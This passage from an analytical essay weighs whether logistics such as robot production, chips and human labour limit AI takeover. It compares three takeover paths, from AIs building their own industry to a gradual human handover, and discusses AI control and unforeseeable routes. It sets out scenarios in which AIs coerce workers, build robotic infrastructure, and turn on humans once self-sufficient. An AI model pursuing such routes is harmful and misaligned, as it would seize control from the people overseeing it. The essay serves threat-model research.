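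The robots would also wear out. Factories would have to replace 3.3 million a year if the robots lasted three years, or all 10 million if they lasted one. The figure probably also leaves out many of the people who would make the robots, since today's AIs use hardly any robots. Still, an error of a factor of three in either direction would change the date by a few years at most. Cotra's and Lee's dates differ by decades mainly because they disagree about when robots will be able to do the work, which we can't determine by counting factories.

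### Three ways to take over

The argument so far has mostly assumed that AIs must replace human industry. Not all takeover scenarios require this, and they differ greatly in what the AIs must supply for themselves.

| Path | What the AIs must supply | What humans supply | Force of the logistical objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs build their own industry first | Robots, factories, mines, power stations and chips | Early construction, perhaps without knowing its purpose | Strong |
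| AIs rely on industry that humans keep running | Enough force or influence to keep people working | Nearly all physical labour | Moderate |
| Humans hand over control step by step | Little or nothing until late in the process | The robots, factories and permission | Weak, except about timing |

**AIs that build their own industry first** face every limit on chips, electricity, gearboxes and construction time. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* outlines a version of this path without superintelligence or nanotechnology. An AI takes power in one country with human help, builds a large robotic infrastructure there, and only then attacks the rest of the world. This path doesn't depend on unknown technology, but its slowest step comes before the attack, when the AI would have to spend years building millions of robots. During that time,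 other countries, with more factories in total, could watch and do the same, and could also refuse to sell it gearboxes. The AI might still win, though not quickly, if the others failed to act or its robots were much better.

**AIs that rely on human industry** would be more like an occupying army. In 1914, First Army could feed its horses from Belgian and French fields but still had to bring up its own shells. An AI could likewise use the existing grid and chip factories, and might need to supply little itself. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over and keep robust control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Lee believes it would be possible, a decade or more before robots could do everything, to have a society in which AIs made all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces followed their instructions. He hopes people would not put up with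 such a society.

People could refuse to work, but the effect would depend on whether the AIs could replace them. In September 1944 the Dutch government in exile called a railway strike to help Operation Market Garden. The Germans brought in railwaymen from home and kept their military trains running, while Dutch cities had a winter of famine, partly because the trains no longer brought food. AIs without robots would have no replacement workers, so a general refusal to work would stop them. But the strikers would suffer first, because shutting down the grid to defeat an AI would also cut off their own water pumps, hospitals and food supply. AI Impacts is right that the AI would need the cooperation of a very large number of people, but most of them already keep the power stations running every day and would have strong reasons to continue.

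The balance would change as AIs needed fewer people. Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether they need a million people or a thousand. Many people out of millions would refuse, but a thousand might all be people who had willingly changed sides or whom the AIs could coerce. The hardest jobs to automate therefore give people some protection, even if they are only a small part of the economy. Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs long before they can do the rest, and somebody would still have to be at a particular mine in Chile to do what the machines couldn't.

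**A gradual handover** removes most of the supply problem, because people build the supply lines themselves and let AIs use them. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can just about produce something without people, "parity" when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. No major industry has reached adequacy. Combine harvesters have raised yields enormously, but if all the farmers disappeared, the harvest would still be zero.

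Cotra applies these milestones to the whole chain that produces and runs AI, from power stations to chip factories. By the time AIs reach supremacy across that chain, she expects every country to rely entirely on an automated military, and thinks it would be trivial for AI systems to take over if they wanted to. They would need no secret factories or reserve of robots. If people agreed to every step of the handover, it would become a takeover only when they tried to take something back and couldn't.

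Slow growth in robot production would still delay the third path as much as the first, because people can't hand the army over to robots that haven't been built. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AIs had the necessary skills. Lee's experience with delivery robots and driverless taxis suggests a longer wait. But a delay on the third path wouldn't cause the AIs to fail, because they could wait while people built everything. On the first path, they might run out of supplies or time before they were ready.

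An AI can also take these paths one after another. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, governments willingly build the industrial zones, and the AIs turn on humans only once the robot economy no longer needs them. The build-up may take longer than the scenario allows, but the AIs do not have to fight for it.

### What a blocked route proves

A critic who finds an impossible step in a takeover story has refuted that story, but may have done little to weaken the general claim that a takeover could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten independent routes to a takeover and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being open. The chance that at least one is open is about 65 per cent. Ruling out one route lowers it only to about 61 per cent. Critics would have to rule out nearly all the routes to make the danger small.

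If all ten routes shared a requirement that had only an even chance of being met, the 65 per cent would fall to about 33. Proving that the requirement could not be met would reduce the chance to zero. A critic would therefore achieve more by ruling out one shared requirement than by refuting many routes separately.

Every path needs electricity and chips, but on the second and third paths people already supply both. A critic needs to find something that every path requires and that humans would not provide. For takeover in general, nobody has found one. For extinction, self-sufficiency is a good candidate, because an AI that wanted to survive would need it before the last people died. Vermeer's fourth requirement, AI Impacts' argument and Cotra's definition all lead to this conclusion, though they differ on much else. AI Impacts notes one exception, an AI with no long-term goals, which might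 not care whether it survived. Such an AI would also have less reason to seek power.

So the logistical objection affects the likely order of events more than whether a takeover could happen. It makes sudden extinction by an AI with only data centres much less plausible, but an AI could still take control early and become self-sufficient later. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes also allows for a slow route in which AIs gain power, the world builds chips and robots for a few decades, and extinction comes only after that. He believes a faster version, but says the difference matters little to whether things end badly.

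A step that is blocked now may only be delayed. A sceptic about nanotechnology has illustrated this with flying machines. Someone in 1600 could have cited the lack of engines and materials to predict, correctly, that such machines were at least a hundred years off, or to conclude, wrongly, that they were impossible. An analyst who finds that robots cannot exist in sufficient numbers by 2028 should give a later date by which they could, or explain why there isn't one.

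Either side could gain from the delay. The commenter who debated Byrnes thought humans would. If AIs outside the large data centres could achieve little, AI control, a set of methods for using AIs safely even if they are trying to cause harm, would be much more likely to work. But AIs also depend less on people as companies automate factories and build data centres with their own power supply. Delay clearly favoured the French in 1914, but here both sides would be drawing on the same industry.

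### Routes that nobody can foresee

People who expect superintelligence to take over easily argue more generally that a much more intelligent opponent would find routes no human analyst had listed, so an audit of the known routes proves little. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a comparison to chess.

Much of this argument is right. Lists of possible routes are usually incomplete, and RAND's three threats were ones that people already worry about. But the chess comparison also supports the logistical objection, because a lone king cannot give checkmate, however brilliant the player. Skill decides the game only if the player has enough pieces, and the objection is that AIs would begin with too few. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that in the real world a clever player can persuade the opponent to hand over pieces. That is a good reply, but it moves the argument from the first path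 to the second and third.

Epoch AI responds to the same worry by starting with a weaker AI that people can reason about. It imagines a billion AIs, each at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If an analyst could show that these AIs would build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much cleverer AIs could too, even if nobody could say how. If the analysis showed that the expert-level AIs probably couldn't, people would at least know which extra abilities they were arguing about.

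Epoch's method works well for showing that a superintelligence would succeed, but it cannot show that one would fail. If a billion experts could do a task, a superintelligence could too, since more intelligence does not make the task harder. But if the experts would fail, something cleverer might still succeed. The method is therefore less useful to critics of takeover scenarios, who need to show that a superintelligence would fail, than to their opponents.

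They can get further by asking why the experts would fail. Some limits come from present methods. The fifteen years spent on the F-35 included a great deal of testing, negotiation and redesign, most of which a better engineer might have avoided. Other limits hold for any engineer. A factory needs a minimum amount of energy, metal has to reach it from somewhere, and an experiment on a slow process takes as long as the process does. Byrnes stresses that a superintelligence would not start out knowing everything and would have to find things out, though he expects it to learn a new field in about a day. It might read and program that fast, but learning how long a new gearbox lasts would take longer unless the AI could predict it from theory or speed up the test.

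A supply estimate about a superintelligence is therefore most reliable if it uses only limits of the second kind and leaves a wide margin for better methods. Few published estimates do this. Neither side has yet counted the people and machines needed to keep today's AIs running, though Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes. Her estimate of tens of millions is a guess, and so is the opposing assumption that a superintelligence would soon need none.
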